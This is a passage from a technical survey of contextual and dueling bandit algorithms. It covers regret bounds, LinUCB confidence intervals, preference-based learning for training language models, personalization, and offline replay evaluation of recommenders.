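Epsilon-greedy would try the three weaker topics equally often. SquareCB gives most of its exploratory trials to the topics with predictions close to the leader's. These are the topics most likely to be misranked, and trying them loses the least expected reward. But the formula doesn't account for uncertainty. Arts gets the same share of trials for a given low prediction, whether that prediction is based on a hundred thousand readers who ignored it or only ten.

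Foster and Rakhlin left uncertainty out for a theoretical reason. LinUCB's width depends on the geometry of linear models. For an arbitrary set of candidate models, general versions of UCB and Thompson sampling can have regret proportional to the number of candidates, whereas SquareCB's regret depends on the logarithm of that number, which is about 14 for a million candidates.

The guarantee assumes that one of the candidates is exactly right. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (2021) covers the case where this is only approximately true, and adds a term of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{K}\,T$ to the regret bound, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error of the best candidate. This term grows linearly with the number of visits $T$. With four arms and an error of 0.01, it comes to about 0.02 clicks per visit, a quarter of the 0.08 that good stories get.

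A neural network can also replace the linear model in UCB. *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* (Zhou, Li and Gu, 2019) introduced NeuralUCB, which scores an arm by adding a width to the network's prediction. It computes the width from the gradient, a list of how much the prediction would change if each weight in the network changed slightly. The width is larger, reflecting more uncertainty, when the arm's gradient points in a direction unlike those of the arms already tried.

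The matrix behind this width has one row and one column for every weight in the network. A small network with six inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units has 10,700 weights, ignoring constant terms, so the matrix has more than 114 million entries. *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (2020) analyses a design with a smaller matrix, which treats the outputs of the last hidden layer as the features and applies UCB exploration to those. For the same network, that matrix has 10,000 entries. However, the algorithm then treats the features as certain, so the width can't reflect a failure by the network to distinguish two kinds of reader.

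### When past choices depend on past clicks

Li and colleagues justify LinUCB's width with a confidence interval. If $\alpha = 1 + \sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2}$, the estimate lies within $\alpha w_a(x)$ of the true expected reward with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $\delta = 0.05$, this gives $\alpha = 2.36$. The derivation requires the clicks to be independent given the contexts in which the arm appeared. LinUCB breaks this condition because earlier clicks help determine when an arm appears again.

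Suppose half of all readers would click on a story. The page shows it once, and shows it a second time only if the first reader clicked. There are three possible histories:

| History | Probability | Average click rate | Total clicks minus total expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No click, then stop | 0.50 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Click, no click | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Click, click | 0.25 | 1 | +1 |

The click rate averages 0.375 over the three histories, although the true rate is 0.5. If the story appeared twice, the first reader must have clicked, so that click is not a fair sample, but the interval is calculated as if it were.

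Chu, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoff Functions*, worked around the problem with a modified algorithm, SupLinUCB. It sorts rounds into separate groups, each with its own level of precision. If any remaining arm is too uncertain for the current level, the algorithm shows that arm and stores the result in that level's group. Otherwise it discards the clearly inferior arms and moves to a finer level. Whether a round enters a group depends on the widths of its confidence intervals, which depend on contexts but not on clicks, so the clicks within each group stay independent. The drawback is that every estimate uses only part of the data. Chu and colleagues note that plain LinUCB is probably sufficient in practice.

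The repair that leaves LinUCB whole came from Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*. The last column of the table contains the idea. Weighted by their probabilities, its entries sum to zero: −0.25 + 0 + 0.25. However the page decides whether to show the story again, the next reader's click still has the correct expectation at the moment of showing. The accumulated error therefore has no tendency to drift up or down, and a bound on its size does not need independence. With $V_t = \lambda I + \sum xx^\top$, which equals LinUCB's matrix when $\lambda = 1$, they proved that

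$$\left|x^\top\hat\theta_t - x^\top\theta\right| \le \sqrt{x^\top V_t^{-1}x}\left(R\sqrt{2\ln\frac{\sqrt{\det V_t/\det(\lambda I)}}{\delta}} + \sqrt{\lambda}\,S\right).$$

Here $\theta$ is the vector of true weights, $S$ is an upper limit on its Euclidean length, and $R$ and $\delta$ are as before. The determinant $\det V_t$ grows as the data cover more directions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the bound holds for all rounds and contexts at once, even if past responses determined every choice.

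The bracket replaces $\alpha$ as the multiplier, which must keep growing, though very slowly, for the interval to stay valid. For one arm with two features, $R = 1/2$, $S = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the multiplier starts at 2.22. It reaches 2.33 after the two showings of P in the example, and 3.15 after a thousand showings divided equally between the two features.

In practice, much smaller values can work better. In the experiments in *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025), LinUCB performed well with $\alpha = 0.1$, the lowest of three values tried. With that setting in the worked example, the page would try C only after twelve readers in a row had ignored P, instead of after one. A multiplier that small gives no guarantee, but whether LinUCB needs one is still in question, as the title of *Does LinUCB Need Valid Confidence Sets?* (2026) shows.

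### What the regret bounds guarantee

The main results for fixed preferences are these, leaving out constants and most logarithms:

| Method | Regret grows at most like | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| SupLinUCB | $\sqrt{dT}$ | linear rewards, finitely many arms |
| Linear UCB with the repaired interval | $d\sqrt{T}$ | linear rewards, any number of arms |
| Thompson sampling | the smaller of $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$ and $d\sqrt{T\ln K}$ | linear rewards |
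| Epsilon-greedy | $T^{2/3}$ | a regression model from a class that contains the truth |
| SquareCB | $\sqrt{KT\cdot \mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)}$ | the same |
| NeuralUCB | $\tilde d\sqrt{T}$ | a very wide network |

$T$ is the number of rounds, $d$ the number of features and $K$ the number of arms. $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)$ is the amount by which the regression model's total squared error exceeds that of the best model in its class. For linear models, it is roughly $d\ln(T/d)$. The effective dimension $\tilde d$ measures how many directions matter to the network's predictions on the contexts that occur. It can be far smaller than the network's number of weights.

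When a bound grows with $\sqrt{T}$, running four times as many rounds halves the bound on the average loss per round. Chu and colleagues also proved that once $T$ is at least $d^2$, no algorithm can improve on $\sqrt{dT}$ in the worst case by more than constant or logarithmic factors.

Anand and Liaw (2025), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits*, cite a lower bound that matches Thompson sampling's extra factor of $\sqrt d$, so the method does explore too little on some problems, and a better proof could not remove the factor. The NeuralUCB bound is hard to apply to any real network because its proof needs layers whose width grows at least as fast as $T^4$. Even a thousand rounds would require an impossibly large network.

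A $\sqrt T$ regret bound is a strong guarantee for a site with millions of visits, but it is nearly uninformative for one person. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues state their bound with all its constants, so we can calculate it for a single reader. With six features, $\lambda = S = 1$, $R = 1/2$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound after 50 stories is about 330 lost clicks, even though the page can lose at most 50. The bound first drops below the number of stories shown after about 16,500 stories, or four and a half years at ten a day. With two features, this takes about 2,400 stories, or eight months.

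The algorithm may do much better than this, since the bound covers the worst case. But a designer who wants to learn one person's preferences in a few dozen interactions can't rely on the theorem and needs a short list of features, weights shared with other people, or a good starting belief. Every bound in the table also assumes that the relation between context and reward stays the same, which is a strong assumption over four and a half years of reading.

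### How the methods compare in recent tests

In recent experiments, no single method was always best, and the ranking depended on the kind of model. Anand and Liaw compared methods on eleven benchmarks, some synthetic and some built from real data. They focused on feel-good Thompson sampling, which explores more aggressively by adding a bonus for models that predict high rewards. In theory, this removes the extra $\sqrt d$. It generally did better than plain Thompson sampling when rewards were linear or followed a logistic curve, as click probabilities often do.

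With neural networks, the order tended to reverse, with plain Thompson sampling doing better than feel-good sampling. The program can't draw a network's weights from an exact bell curve, so it has to approximate the draws. Larger bonuses helped when the draws were accurate but hurt when they were noisy. In several cases, feel-good sampling deteriorated rapidly while plain Thompson sampling stayed competitive. Feel-good sampling has the better guarantee, but that guarantee assumes exact draws, so it was a poor guide to performance with neural networks.

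SquareCB has done well at choosing several items at once. *Optimal and Efficient Contextual Combinatorial Semi-bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026) tested a version that selects a whole list and observes the reward of each item in it. On two public ranking datasets, this version had the highest final average reward among the online learners, which included LinUCB and epsilon-greedy. An older algorithm related to SquareCB, which observed only the total reward for each list, had the lowest. Both use predictions to spread their choices, so the results suggest that detailed feedback matters at least as much as the exploration rule.

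The first thing to settle when choosing a method is probably whether the rewards are linear. Linear methods take little compute, and their uncertainty estimates are exact if the model is right. If the model is wrong, more careful exploration won't help much, because the algorithm will estimate the wrong weights more precisely. Many tests of these methods also leave out anything that changes over time. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026), for example, tested LinUCB, Thompson sampling and a third method on linear and non-linear rewards in an environment it describes as "fully stationary".

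### What exploration costs people

How the burden of exploration is shared among readers depends on the method. Epsilon-greedy spreads it evenly, since every reader has the same chance of a random story. LinUCB explores more with new stories and unusual readers. A reader whose features differ from everyone else's has wide confidence intervals for every arm, so LinUCB experiments more on that reader than on a typical one. Such readers also have the most to gain, since the algorithm has the least data about them, but only if they come back or others like them arrive.

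People may also stop cooperating with an algorithm that keeps trying different options. Bao, Danwitz and colleagues tested this in *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration* (2022) with 600 online participants. Each task had 70 rounds, and in each round a participant opened one of ten boxes, which gave points that varied around that box's fixed average. After three tasks alone, most participants did three more with advice from an algorithm, while a control group continued without it.

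The adviser scored each box by its estimated average plus $\varphi$ times its uncertainty, which is LinUCB's rule without the context. Bao and colleagues set $\varphi$ to 0.4 for an exploitative adviser, 1.4 for a balanced one and 3.3 for an explorative one. In simulations without people, the three earned about 61, 62 and 61 points per choice, respectively.

| Adviser | Choices matching the advice, per task | Average points |
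|---|---|---|
| Exploitative | 57.2 | 60.4 |
| Balanced | 54.2 | 60.8 |
| Explorative | 35.0 | 60.0 |
| None | | 58.9 |

Participants followed the explorative adviser much less often. They still scored slightly more points than the control group, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

Some of the gap in matches would appear even if people ignored the advice, because an exploitative adviser recommends the box with the best record, which many people would open anyway. Bao and colleagues therefore also fitted a model of each participant's own choices, and they conclude that people were more willing to follow an adviser that explored less than they themselves did. Participants did not especially favor advice that matched their own taste for exploration. They responded to consistency, perhaps because people take a steady adviser to be a competent one. Once the analysis accounted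 for how often the adviser changed its recommendation, the similarity between adviser and participant explained little.

The journal version of the study (2025) adds that when people ignore advice, they may try a narrower range of options because they fall back on established habits. Ignored advice also deprives the algorithm of data. The adviser learned only from the boxes that participants opened, so when a participant refused a recommendation to test a neglected box, it learned nothing about that box. The effect could be worse on a news page. If a reader who no longer trusted the page's odd suggestions scrolled past one, LinUCB would record a reward of 0 and count it against the story.

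## Learning from comparisons, including feedback on language models

A contextual dueling bandit shows a person two arms and learns only which one they preferred. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a search engine that mixes the results of two ranking methods into one list and records which method's links the user clicks. Researchers have adjusted exoskeletons to their wearers in a similar way, and developers train language models on people's choices between two replies.

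### What one comparison reveals

Most of these algorithms use the Bradley-Terry model, as Ji, Wang and colleagues did when they set comparisons against ratings. In terms of the utility $u(x,a)$ of arm $a$ in context $x$ and the logistic function $\sigma$, its formula is

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(u(x,a)-u(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(v)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-v}}.$$

Suppose an assistant offers two replies to a question, with utilities 1.0 and 0.6. The difference is 0.4, and $\sigma(0.4)$ is 0.60, so people choose the first reply 60 per cent of the time. Utilities of 11.0 and 10.6 would give the same 60 per cent, so comparisons cannot show whether both replies are good or both are bad. If a reply is compared with itself, the probability is 50 per cent whatever its utility, so the algorithm learns nothing from the comparison.

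The usual regret compares the best arm with the average of the two arms shown:

$$R(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(u(x_t,a_t^*)-\tfrac12\big(u(x_t,a_t)+u(x_t,b_t)\big)\Big).$$

If the reply worth 1.0 is the best available, showing it beside the other adds 0.2 to the regret. Unless two arms tie for best, the only pair with no regret is the best arm paired with itself, and that comparison gives no information. In an ordinary bandit, by contrast, each showing of the best arm adds data about it. A more lenient measure, weak regret, counts only the shortfall of the better arm in the pair. It suits an assistant whose users read both replies and keep one.

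### Estimating utilities and choosing the pair

Saha and Gopalan (2020), in *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, assume that utility is a weighted sum of features, as LinUCB does for reward. Let $z$ be the features of the first arm minus those of the second, and let $o$ be 1 if the first arm won and 0 otherwise. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the set of weights that makes the observed outcomes most probable, and it solves

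$$\sum_{\tau}\big(o_\tau-\sigma(z_\tau^\top\hat\theta)\big)\,z_\tau=0.$$

Suppose a reply with a table beats an otherwise identical reply without one in six of eight comparisons. The equation becomes $6 = 8\,\sigma(\hat\theta)$, so the weight on tables is $\ln 3$, or 1.10. If the table had won all eight, no finite weight would solve the equation, because $\sigma$ never reaches 1. Later versions of the method add a penalty on large weights, like the one in ridge regression. With a standard-size penalty, six wins give a weight of 0.68 and eight wins give 1.48.

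Saha and Gopalan's first algorithm, Maximum-Informative-Pair, measures the uncertainty about each pair using LinUCB's width with the difference $z$ in place of the context, $w=\sqrt{z^\top V^{-1}z}$, where $V$ sums $zz^\top$ over past comparisons. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) restates the algorithm with the penalty included.

1. Fit the weights to all comparisons so far.
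2. Discard every arm that trails some other arm by more than $\eta$ times the width of that pair, where $\eta$ plays the part of LinUCB's $\alpha$.
3. Of the arms that remain, show the two whose pair has the largest width.
4. Record which one the person preferred and update $V$.

Suppose an assistant can answer in four styles, each of the last three has one feature of its own, and the assistant has so far compared each of them only with the plain style. With $\eta=1$ and $V$ starting at the identity matrix, the estimates are these:

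| Style | Wins against plain | Estimated utility | Width against plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | | 0 | |
| Table | 6 of 8 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Long | 2 of 3 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Informal | 1 of 1 | 0.40 | 0.71 |

Plain trails table by 0.68, which is more than the width of 0.33, so the algorithm discards plain. The widths of the remaining pairs are 0.60 for table against long, 0.78 for table against informal and 0.87 for long against informal. The assistant shows the long and informal replies because that pair has the largest width, and leaves out table even though it has the best estimate.

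Other algorithms always include the leader, the arm with the highest estimate. One common rule chooses as its challenger the arm with the highest sum of estimate and width. Here informal scores 0.40 + 0.78 = 1.18 and long scores 0.29 + 0.60 = 0.89, so the algorithm compares table with informal. In *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Di, Jin and colleagues (2023) proposed choosing both arms at once by maximizing the sum of their estimates and a bonus for the pair's width. With a bonus of one width, table and informal score 1.87, while table paired with itself scores 1.37. As the widths shrink, table paired with itself comes to score higher, and the algorithm stops exploring. In their simulations, this joint rule and a leader-and-challenger rule both had slightly lower regret than Maximum-Informative-Pair, perhaps because the latter chooses purely by uncertainty.

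Deb and colleagues point out that a user who is repeatedly asked to compare two unhelpful answers has little reason to keep trusting the system. They score each reply by its chance of beating the best one available. The running total for the better reply in each pair must stay above a set fraction of the total a trusted older system would have scored. When a proposed pair might break this limit, their algorithm instead shows the older system's reply beside a promising one it is unsure about. Showing the older system's reply twice would also be safe, but the algorithm would stop learning when it most needed data. In simulations, the constrained algorithms never broke the limit but had moderately higher regret, while the unconstrained ones broke it in early rounds in nearly all settings.

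### How fast these algorithms learn

Saha and Gopalan proved that the regret of Maximum-Informative-Pair grows no faster than $d\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of features. Their second algorithm, Stagewise-Adaptive-Duel, applies SupLinUCB's grouping of rounds to comparisons and has a regret bound of $\sqrt{dT\log K}$ for $K$ arms.

They also proved that no algorithm can achieve worst-case regret below $\sqrt{dT}$. The proof turns an ordinary contextual bandit into a dueling one. It starts with a bandit with linear rewards whose noise follows the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. It simulates each duel by playing one arm, then the other, and reporting only which reward was larger. The difference between two Gumbel errors follows the logistic curve, so these reports have exactly the probabilities of the Bradley-Terry model. A dueling algorithm with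 regret below $\sqrt{dT}$ would therefore solve the ordinary problem with less regret than Chu and colleagues proved possible.

For a modest number of arms, regret grows with $d$ and $T$ in the same way whether the algorithm receives rewards or only comparisons. In simulations with 80 arms and 1,500 rounds, Maximum-Informative-Pair fell behind the staged algorithm as the number of features grew, as the extra $\sqrt d$ in its bound predicts. It often did better than the staged algorithm on other problems, despite its weaker guarantee.

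These bounds treat every comparison as equally noisy. If the first arm wins with probability $p$, the variance of the outcome is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.24 at 60 per cent and about 0.01 at 99 per cent. Di and colleagues designed an algorithm whose regret bound has the leading term

$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sigma_t^2},$$

where $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance in round $t$ and $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the utility differences that can occur. When people always agree about which arm is better, this term vanishes and the bound no longer grows with $\sqrt T$. In simulations with five features, 32 arms and 4,000 rounds, the algorithm had lower average regret than three others, and its regret fell when they made the comparisons more decisive.

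### Why one-sided comparisons teach little

The factor $1/\kappa$ works in the opposite direction. When one reply nearly always wins, comparisons show which is better but give little information about how much better it is. Raising the difference in utility from 0 to 1 moves the chance of winning from 50 to 73 per cent. Raising it from 5 to 6 moves the chance only from 99.3 to 99.8 per cent, which takes many comparisons to detect. To estimate a difference with a standard error of 0.5, an algorithm needs about 16 comparisons if the replies are equally good and about 600 if the true difference is 5. The size of the difference matters because the algorithm uses the same weights to rank other pairs.

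Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, show how large the factor $1/\kappa$ can be. If utilities lie between −5 and 5, two options can differ in utility by as much as 10, where the curve is so flat that $1/\kappa$ exceeds 22,000. Earlier guarantees multiplied the whole regret bound by this number, as if every comparison were as uninformative as the most one-sided one.

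A good algorithm soon stops making such comparisons because it shows pairs of strong arms, which have similar utilities. The logistic curve is steepest where the utilities are equal, with a slope of 1/4. Ben Yahmed and colleagues used this to prove a bound for their algorithm, GINOP, which chooses both arms at once. With linear utilities, the bound is about $2d\sqrt T + d^3/\kappa$, so the large factor $1/\kappa$ multiplies only the term without $\sqrt T$. They conclude that preference feedback is statistically as efficient as direct rewards.

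When utilities span a wide range, that conclusion holds only after very many comparisons. With ten features and utilities between −5 and 5, the second term is about 22 million, and the first term exceeds it only after more than a trillion comparisons. With utilities between −1 and 1, the first term exceeds the second after about 230,000 comparisons. These figures again ignore constants and logarithms. In much shorter simulations of 2,000 rounds, with ten features and 30 arms, GINOP had lower regret than three earlier algorithms.

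### Preferences that run in a circle

A population of users can have circular preferences, which no model that assigns one utility to each arm can fit. Suppose 40 per cent of users rank three replies A, B, C, another 40 per cent rank them C, A, B, and the remaining 20 per cent rank them B, C, A. Then 80 per cent prefer A to B, 60 per cent prefer B to C, and 60 per cent prefer C to A.

If an algorithm compares each pair equally often and fits the Bradley-Terry model, it gives A the highest utility, because A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons on average, against 50 per cent for C and 40 per cent for B. The algorithm then shows everyone A, although most users prefer C to A, and more data would not correct this.

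Earlier work on dueling bandits mostly assumed that some arm beats every other, a *Condorcet winner*, but the example has none. Dudík and colleagues instead proposed the *von Neumann winner*, a set of probabilities for choosing an arm at random so that the chosen arm wins at least half the time against any fixed arm. In the example, it picks C with probability 0.6 and A and B with probability 0.2 each. Its chance of winning against A is 0.6 × 0.6 from picking C, plus 0.2 × 0.5 from picking A itself, plus 0.2 × 0.2 from picking B, which adds up to one half. The same calculation gives one half against B and C.

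Such a winner always exists. In a game where two players each name an arm and the player whose arm people prefer wins, the rules are the same for both players, so neither can have an advantage. Von Neumann's minimax theorem therefore guarantees a way of choosing arms at random that gives a player at least an even chance of winning against any opponent.

Choosing the arm with the highest average win rate would be simpler, but that average depends on which other arms are included. Adding three copies of A raises C's average to 56 per cent and lowers A's to 54, although nobody's preferences have changed. The von Neumann winner still picks C with probability 0.6 and splits A's share among the copies. This robustness to copies matters more with contexts, where Dudík and colleagues compare whole policies, because a large set of policies may contain many that behave identically.

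Their simplest method runs two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm, each of which chooses one arm of the pair and is rewarded when its arm wins. Its regret is low, but its time and memory grow in proportion to the number of policies, so it can't be used with a set as large as all decision trees. They also gave methods that need far less computation but learn more slowly.

Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, closed this gap and introduced a stricter measure, *best-response regret*. Let $f^*(x)[a,b]$ be the chance that $a$ beats $b$ in context $x$ minus the chance that it loses. Each round adds

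$$\max_{a}\;\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[f^*(x_t)[a,a_t]+f^*(x_t)[a,b_t]\big],$$

where the average is over the learner's random choice of the pair $(a_t,b_t)$. This is the margin by which an opponent could win if the opponent knew everyone's preferences and the learner's probabilities. An assistant that always shows A loses 0.2 per round, because the opponent names C and wins 60 to 40. The von Neumann winner loses nothing. Dudík and colleagues' measure makes the opponent commit to one policy from a fixed set for the whole run, while here the opponent can adapt to every context.

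Their algorithm runs in reasonable time and keeps best-response regret below a constant times $\sqrt{KT\cdot\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)}$, the same form as SquareCB's bound. It requires the set of candidate models to contain the true preference function. Without that assumption, no algorithm can guarantee that best-response regret grows more slowly than $T$.

Randomising among A, B and C is needed only when the context doesn't identify the three groups.

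### Training language models on comparisons

When raters compare a language model's replies, the prompt is the context, each possible reply is an arm, and a rater's choice between two replies is the outcome of a duel. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to the raters' choices, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula, and then train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

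Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, treated RLHF as a contextual dueling bandit. For their experiments they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that does without a separate reward model. DPO defines the reward of reply $y$ to prompt $x$ from the language model itself:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

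Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives the reply, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the probability that the starting model gives it. Training with this reward in the Bradley-Terry formula raises the probability of the replies that raters preferred, relative to the starting model.

The number $\beta$ also sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model, a penalty that a bandit does not have. Suppose two replies have utilities 1.0 and 0.6, and the starting model is equally likely to write either. A bandit should eventually always choose the first. With $\beta=0.4$, the optimal model under the penalty writes the first reply 73 per cent of the time, because the log-odds are (1.0 - 0.6)/0.4 = 1. Developers accept the lower average utility because the reward model is only an estimate, and optimizing for it too strongly can produce replies that score well but read badly.

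The bandit frame also fits loosely because raters often compare a fixed set of replies before training begins, so no algorithm explores. If the dataset contains no informal replies, the model can't learn that people like them. Training also usually pools all the raters and fits a single reward to their comparisons. The pooled preferences can then form a cycle like the one above, and averaging hides the preferences of a minority.

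### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

Labels cost money, so several groups have designed algorithms that choose which pairs of replies a person should judge. Ji, He and Gu proved that, for linear utilities, their algorithm needs on the order of $d^2/\Delta^2$ labels, however long it runs, if the best reply to every prompt beats all the inferior ones by at least a fixed gap $\Delta$. However, the algorithm requires $\Delta$ as an input, and real replies can be arbitrarily close in quality.

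Their practical version works with DPO. It requests a label only when the model's rewards for the two replies differ by less than 1.5, which means the model predicts the winner with less than 82 per cent confidence. For other pairs, it trains the model on the model's own prediction. They tested it on a seven-billion-parameter language model and a dataset of about 62,000 labelled pairs, and scored the results on six standard benchmarks.

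| Training | Labels used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| DPO, all pairs | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| Selected pairs plus the model's own predictions | 32,000 | 59.01 |
| Selected pairs only, best of three settings | 43,000 | 58.50 |

The selective method averaged slightly higher than ordinary DPO with half the labels, but the last row suggests that the choice of pairs wasn't the reason. Without the model's own predictions as extra labels, the selected pairs did no better than ordinary DPO stopped early with fewer labels. The lead also came from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. On the other five, ordinary DPO averaged 62.0 and the selective method 61.7.

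An algorithm can also choose the prompt. In *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Verma, Lin and colleagues (2025) pick the prompt for which some pair of replies has the largest width. A neural network estimates the utility of each reply. The algorithm picks the reply with the highest estimate first, then uses an uncertainty bonus or Thompson sampling to pick the second. They want a model that does well even on its worst prompt, and they prove that the worst-case loss shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of comparisons. Picking prompts uniformly at random can leave a loss that never shrinks, because rare kinds of prompt get too few comparisons. Their experiments support the method, but they used synthetic preferences, and simulated raters follow the Bradley-Terry model more closely than people are likely to.

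### When people want different replies

Pooling comparisons from all raters gives the algorithm plenty of data, but it learns the preferences of an average person. Fitting a separate model to each rater avoids this averaging but leaves each model with few comparisons. In *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025) pool only raters who seem to have similar preferences.

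Their first algorithm works from a fixed dataset. It estimates each user's weights by maximum likelihood and gives each estimate a margin of error based on the direction that the user's comparisons cover least. Someone who has compared many long replies with short ones, but never seen a table, gets a wide margin. The algorithm then uses a similarity threshold to decide which users count as neighbours of the person it wants to serve, and it fits that person's weights to everyone's comparisons together. The loss has a bound of order

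$$\frac{\sqrt d\,\big(1+\hat\gamma\sqrt{N_1}\big)}{\sqrt{\lambda}},$$

where $\hat\gamma$ is the threshold, $N_1$ is the number of comparisons borrowed from people whose tastes in fact differ, and $\lambda$ measures how well the pooled data cover their weakest direction. A generous threshold brings in more data and raises $\lambda$, but it also lets in more of the wrong people.

The second algorithm may ask the person extra questions about the direction that the existing data cover least. For example, a user who has never seen a table would get a comparison that includes one. When the existing data are badly unbalanced, one such answer can be as useful as up to $d$ ordinary ones.

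Liu and colleagues tested both algorithms on synthetic data and on comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, measuring the gap between the chosen replies and the best ones. With fixed data, they report a 61 per cent improvement in this gap over K-means, a standard clustering method. In the second test, each method started with 20 per cent of the data and ran for 500 rounds. Targeted questions improved the gap by 58 per cent compared with random ones, so the choice of comparisons clearly helped here, unlike in the DPO experiment. One likely reason is that the questions covered what was missing from the data, whereas the DPO rule depended only on how close the two rewards were.

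In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) study how much a service could gain from treating users separately. They used about 115,000 votes from Arena, a website where people compare replies from two anonymous language models, to estimate how utility depends on accuracy, style features such as length and tables, and the model that wrote the reply. They also estimated how much these tastes vary between people. Someone with average tastes picks a reply with a table over an otherwise identical one 54 per cent of the time. But 42 per cent of users prefer the reply without the table, and a system that learned only the average taste would keep giving them tables.

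They then simulated 1,000 users, each choosing among ten models' replies to 4,916 prompts. The baseline always showed the reply from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model for the average user. A router is a program that selects which reply to show. A router that used only the prompt and the replies had a predicted win rate of 54 per cent against this baseline. One that also used information about the user's tastes reached 65 per cent.

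Both routers in the study start with the preferences they need and neither has to explore, so the study isn't itself a bandit experiment. But it includes a simulation that resembles a dueling bandit, in which the system must learn each new user's tastes. In every round, the system shows a reply from the model it currently rates best for the user beside one from another model picked at random. Its estimates are initially based on the whole population, and it updates them after each choice. Over 40 comparisons, the win rate rose from 53 to 60 per cent, which closed 58 per cent of the gap in utility between the two routers. This is much faster than the worst-case bounds suggest, largely because the system starts with information about how tastes vary and only has to place one person within that range. Using uncertainty to choose the second model, instead of picking it at random, might work even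 better.

Showing the best of ten replies requires generating all ten. When the system had to pick a model before seeing any reply, the win rate after 40 comparisons was 54 per cent. Telling one model what the user likes was cheaper and worked better. On a smaller set of 100 prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro with these instructions won 68 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for the router that had information about the user. But 42 per cent of Gemini's gain over its ordinary replies came from links, and the preference model gives credit for a link whether or not it works.

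Fradkin and colleagues collected no new votes, so every win rate is a prediction from the same preference model that guides the routers. If that model predicts people's preferences incorrectly, the routers will make the same errors and the test can't detect them. They also treated each vote as if it came from a different person, and assumed in the simulations that a user's tastes stay the same across prompts. Some of the variation they attribute to differences between people may therefore come from the same person wanting different things on different occasions, in which case 40 past choices would predict the next one less well than in the simulations.

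## Recommendation: testing on logged data and results in use

A recommender's log records responses only to what that recommender showed, so a company that wants to replace it can't simply score the new policy on last month's log. The company can test the new policy directly with an A/B test, randomly assigning some visitors to it and others to the old one. But Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, point out that these tests take a lot of engineering and can give visitors a worse page. A simulator avoids both problems, but its results depend on how well its designers have modelled the readers. *Off-policy evaluation* uses data collected under one policy to estimate how well another would have done.

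### Replay

The simplest method, replay, needs a log in which the site chose every arm uniformly at random. It goes through the log one visit at a time.

1. Give the algorithm the context of the next visit, but hide the arm and the response.
2. Let the algorithm choose an arm.
3. If it chooses the arm in the log, reveal the response, add it to the score and let the algorithm learn from it.
4. If it chooses any other arm, discard the visit and leave the algorithm as it was.

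The estimate is the average reward over the visits kept. On SimpleNews, with its four topics, the random log matches the algorithm's choice one time in four, whichever topic the algorithm picks and whoever the reader is. A sports fan's visit is therefore as likely to be kept as anyone else's, and the visits kept are a fair sample of all visits. Li and colleagues proved by induction that every possible history of visits, choices and responses has the same probability in replay as on the live page. If this holds for the first $t-1$ visits kept, it holds for the first $t$, because the match in step 3 depends only on the log's random choice. Replay therefore gives an unbiased estimate even for an algorithm that changes as it learns.

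But replay keeps only one visit in $K$, so a log of 100,000 visits with 20 articles to choose from leaves about 5,000. A click rate of 5 per cent measured on 5,000 visits has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so an improvement from 5 to 5.25 per cent would be too small to distinguish from random variation.

An unbiased estimate can also be badly wrong in a single run. Li and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that chooses between two arms based on its first visitor, then shows the chosen arm forever. If one arm always gets a click and the other never does, each run has a click rate of 0 or 1, although the average over many runs is 0.5. Real algorithms were much steadier. Over 100 replays, each on a random half of one day's log, LinUCB's click rate varied by about 1 per cent of its mean.

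The proof assumes that visits are independent and identically distributed, meaning each is a fresh draw from a population of readers that doesn't change. A news page breaks this assumption because articles come and go, and a reader who has already seen a story twice is less likely to click on it the third time. Li and colleagues dealt with repeats by counting one person's consecutive views of an article as a single visit.

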